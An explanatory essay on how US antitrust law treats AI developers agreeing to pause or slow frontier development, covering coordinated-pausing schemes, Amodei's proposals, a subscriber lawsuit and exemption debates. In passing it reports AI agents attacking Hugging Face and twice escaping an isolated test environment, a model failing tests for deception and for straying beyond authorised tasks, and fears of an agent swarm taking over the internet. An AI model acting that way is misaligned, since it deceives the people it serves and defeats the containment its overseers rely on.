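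The fear has some basis, though. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that customers sued the four developers in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow down. A cautious lawyer may now advise a developer to avoid meeting with rivals, even about jailbreaks, in case someone later presents those meetings as evidence of a wider deal.

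Antitrust law probably does little to deter companies from sharing attack signals. It probably deters them more from working together on unreleased models and common standards, where past cases are less reassuring. New guidelines would help there, and the agencies could write them without Congress. But guidelines wouldn't stop private lawsuits, and a later administration could withdraw them, as happened with the last ones. A company that wants certainty against private plaintiffs needs a statute, and the one that comes closest to providing it has lapsed twice since 2025.

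## Agreements to slow development or hold back a model

An agreement to slow down or stop is the hardest kind of safety cooperation to defend under antitrust law. Developers can share jailbreaks just as effectively without mentioning release dates. But an agreement to delay a dangerous model protects the public through the delay itself, and that delay is an output restriction, meaning that competitors have agreed to make, develop or sell less than they otherwise would. US courts usually condemn such agreements per se.

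A joint delay could be very valuable because it can hold off misuse for longer than one developer's delay. Suppose a new model can help someone design a more infectious virus, and four other developers are within three months of building a similar model. If only the first developer holds its model back, someone who wants to design the virus has to wait three months at most. If all five hold theirs back, that person has to wait until they have built safeguards or until a developer outside the agreement catches up.

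### How a coordinated pause would work

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a detailed plan in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). As Felstead summarises it, the plan has five steps:

1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and also stop work on similar models.
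4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

In the virus example, the first developer would stop work on its model when it failed the test. The other four would stop work on comparable models, even if theirs had passed every test so far. They would also hold back related research, since a paper could help someone outside the scheme build a similar model.

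Because of the third step, one developer's mistake delays all of them. Suppose five developers each test two models a year, and each test has a 3% chance of wrongly failing a harmless model. That makes an average of 0.3 false alarms a year. If each false alarm leads to a two-month pause and only the affected developer stops, the industry loses an average of 0.6 developer-months of work a year. If all five stop, it loses three developer-months.

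An agreement that every developer stops when any one of them detects a danger catches more real dangers, provided the developers use different tests. Suppose five developers have models with the same dangerous ability, and each developer's test has a 60% chance of detecting it. If the tests are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one detects it. The true figure would be lower because real tests would tend to miss some of the same things, but developers could still gain by agreeing to stop together while using different tests.

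Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Felstead finds that the legal risk rises the more firmly developers commit to one another.

| Version | What the developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to stop | Little |
| Common auditor | Each promises the same auditor to stop if its own model or a rival's fails | Substantial, but easier to defend |
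| Pausing agreement | They promise one another to have their models tested, report failures and stop | High, and perhaps illegal per se |
| Pausing required by law | Nothing, because they have to obey the law anyway | None |

If developers each contract with a common auditor instead of with one another, one company's failed test still stops another company's product, so the separate contracts work much like a single agreement. Felstead thinks using an independent auditor with objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. He compares this to sport, where the Supreme Court accepted in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that teams must agree on some rules to have a game to sell. The comparison seems weak for AI, because companies already sell models without a pausing scheme.

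OpenAI's Charter contains an older promise of a similar kind. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-like abilities across the board) before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. With that consent, there might be an agreement to restrict output. The Charter is vague about when the promise applies, so this may never happen.

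### Why a workable pause is easy to prove

Each developer would want to know that its rivals had stopped. Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by secretly working during a pause. If inspectors had an 80% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $625 million to make cheating unprofitable. The developers would therefore need inspections, a duty to report failed tests, and a large fine that everyone had accepted in advance.

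As Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), these same features would prove to a court that an agreement existed and show its terms. Price-fixing cartels also need to detect and punish cheats, so a well-designed pause would closely resemble an effective cartel. A vague understanding would leave less evidence, but no company could safely rely on it.

Felstead cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all developers to pause training their most advanced models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. He thinks they kept training because none could be confident that the others would pause too. Some may have disagreed with the letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from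 them about the dangers of later ones.

### From Anthropic's pledge to the September essay

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics were still citing the decision in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

In June the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design its own successor. According to a passage Felstead quotes, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company that stopped alone would only change who was in the lead. The essay called for several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and for rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

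The June essay is consistent with the February decision, since Anthropic no longer promised to stop alone but was willing to stop with others. The essay also put the company in an awkward legal position, because a firm that publicly tells competitors it will produce less if they do too comes close to offering them a deal.

In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. AP reports that they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

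Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his essay of 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

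- each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to its models and training
- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress
- democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second were legally difficult and needed the government's help. He wrote that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but wouldn't have to take part in the developers' discussions.

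Amodei also stressed that pacing development doesn't mean halting it. The difference matters a lot to the companies and their customers, but it probably has little effect on how the law would classify an agreement. Competitors who agree to improve their products a little more slowly are still restricting output, just as competitors who agree to raise prices by 1% are still fixing prices.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly welcomed the essay the day it appeared. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The next day, Chris Lehane confirmed that joint safety work was already under way.

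Altman and Amodei may have disagreed less than it seemed. Altman was talking about starting to build public confidence in safety, which could mean joint testing or common standards, and the law permits a fair amount of both. Amodei wanted a waiver because he was also thinking of limits on the speed of progress.

Most of this debate was about AI systems escaping human control, not about people misusing them. But the law would apply in much the same way to an agreement to hold back a model that could help someone make a weapon.

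### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They allege in *Buist v. Anthropic* that the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, making paid subscriptions worth less. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide and want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

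The plaintiffs' complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and contains no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings, as Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they treat Amodei's essay as the offer. They also argue that his request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

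The plaintiffs accept that any of the companies may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals agree to hold back together so that none has to answer for its own choice. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also makes the objection on safety grounds, saying that AI could escape human control if powerful companies set the rules in self-serving private deals.

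The best precedent for the plaintiffs may be *Interstate Circuit*, in which a Texas cinema operator's letter reached all the film distributors at once and none had much reason to comply alone. Amodei's essay likewise reached every rival, and Anthropic had explained in June why stopping alone would achieve little. A stronger case for pausing together therefore makes it easier to argue that companies that slow down must have agreed to do so.

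But the film distributors went on to impose the restrictions. The subscribers still have to show that the AI companies promised something rather than merely welcomed an idea. None of the statements that AP and Stan report sets a speed or a date. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both released new models in November, which suggests they weren't holding back, although the subscribers could reply that better models would have come sooner without an agreement. The July statement is weak evidence because it asked the government to act, and competitors are allowed to ask for a law together.

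Damages would also be hard to calculate. Suppose an agreement delays a model from January to April, and the model would have been worth an extra $3 a month to each of ten million subscribers. Together they would have lost $90 million, or $270 million after tripling. But the plaintiffs would need evidence for both the $3 and the January date, even though nobody used the model during those months.

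By early December 2026 there was no known ruling in the case. The companies' obvious first move is to ask the judge to dismiss it under *Twombly*, arguing that each had its own reasons for what it said and did. Even if they succeed, they may discuss such plans less openly because of the lawsuit. That would be a pity, because customers and critics can at least object to a public proposal.

### Who opposes an exemption, and why

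Accounts differ about what the companies want. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Permission to discuss the pace of development is much narrower than permission to agree on it, so someone could reasonably support only the first.

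The administration's "moat-digging" charge is that the leading companies want to protect their position. Godoy reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had voiced the same suspicion three days after Amodei's essay, without naming Anthropic.

President Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, calling efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asking why the industry's leaders would want regulation that he said could bankrupt them. Regulation could harm the whole industry and still harm small companies most, but the two men were plainly worried about different things.

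According to Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026), an unnamed senior official said in late September that the FTC was investigating the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC enforces consumer protection law as well as antitrust law, so the investigation isn't evidence that it regards the talk of a slowdown as a cartel.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom on safety. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Suppose a leader is four months ahead of its nearest rival. If everyone stops for six months, it keeps its lead, but if it stops alone, it ends up two months behind. A leader therefore has a commercial reason to insist on a joint pause, even if its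 fears are sincere. We can't judge from its motives whether the pause would be good for anyone else.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse, but they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

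In November, antitrust experts told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that they mostly preferred guidance to an exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. One thought the major developers had already proved they lacked the right incentives, and wanted the government to regulate AI directly. Another thought a standards body could deal with safety under existing law. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination between companies without an exemption or guidance would be a slippery slope.

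Guidance would help a pause less than it would help most other kinds of cooperation. The agencies could explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, as Felstead suggests, or grant an informal waiver, but subscribers could still sue. Only Congress could rule out such lawsuits, and Hawley's answer suggests how hard that would be. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies but wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop them from using it to hide ordinary collusion. One such condition might be that a government official attends every meeting. Amodei considered this unnecessary, but it would reduce some of the suspicion.

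### Holding back a model alone

A developer needs no exemption to hold back its own model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but called off the release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with keeping to authorised tasks.

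OpenAI also halted some of its training that month. Fortune reported on 26 September that the company was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped from an isolated test environment.

The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came ten days after the subscribers sued, so their lawyers might cite it as evidence of the alleged agreement. OpenAI's best answer would be its own test results, which gave it a reason to hold the model back whatever its rivals did. Records of failed tests and the resulting pauses would help defend a company that decided alone, but would help the plaintiffs if companies had agreed to pause.

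OpenAI's decision didn't oblige anyone else to wait. OpenAI also gave up fairly little, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A company might be much less willing to hold back a model for a year.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution, since businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or goes beyond their instructions. But a model that would help a stranger make a weapon can be just as useful to ordinary customers as a safer one, so the company that holds it back bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to the public. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is therefore only modest evidence that developers would hold back models to prevent misuse.

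### A pause required by law

If a law required developers to stop when a model crossed a threshold, companies that obeyed it wouldn't be conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Such a law would bind developers that would never have signed an agreement, and inspectors could check compliance without creating evidence of a cartel. The White House accord of September is voluntary, so it doesn't have this effect.

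By November, Amodei had moved towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements. Three would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators a place inside the company. Another would set speed limits to keep AI from taking over the whole job of designing its successors, and the last would regulate the pace of the most advanced work. Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with the support in Anthropic's June essay for giving the world the option of a temporary pause. He may be ruling out only a permanent stop, but a law that can halt progress would need different triggers from one that slows it.

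Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A developer that obeyed such an order would need no antitrust exemption. But the order would cover only that model, so rivals with similar models could continue until the government proved its case against them too. Alaga and Schuett's third step, in which everyone with a similar model stops, would need a broader law or an agreement.

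An American law would still leave out most foreign developers. Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind. If American companies stopped for longer than that and Chinese ones didn't, people could soon download a model about as capable as the ones the law was holding back.
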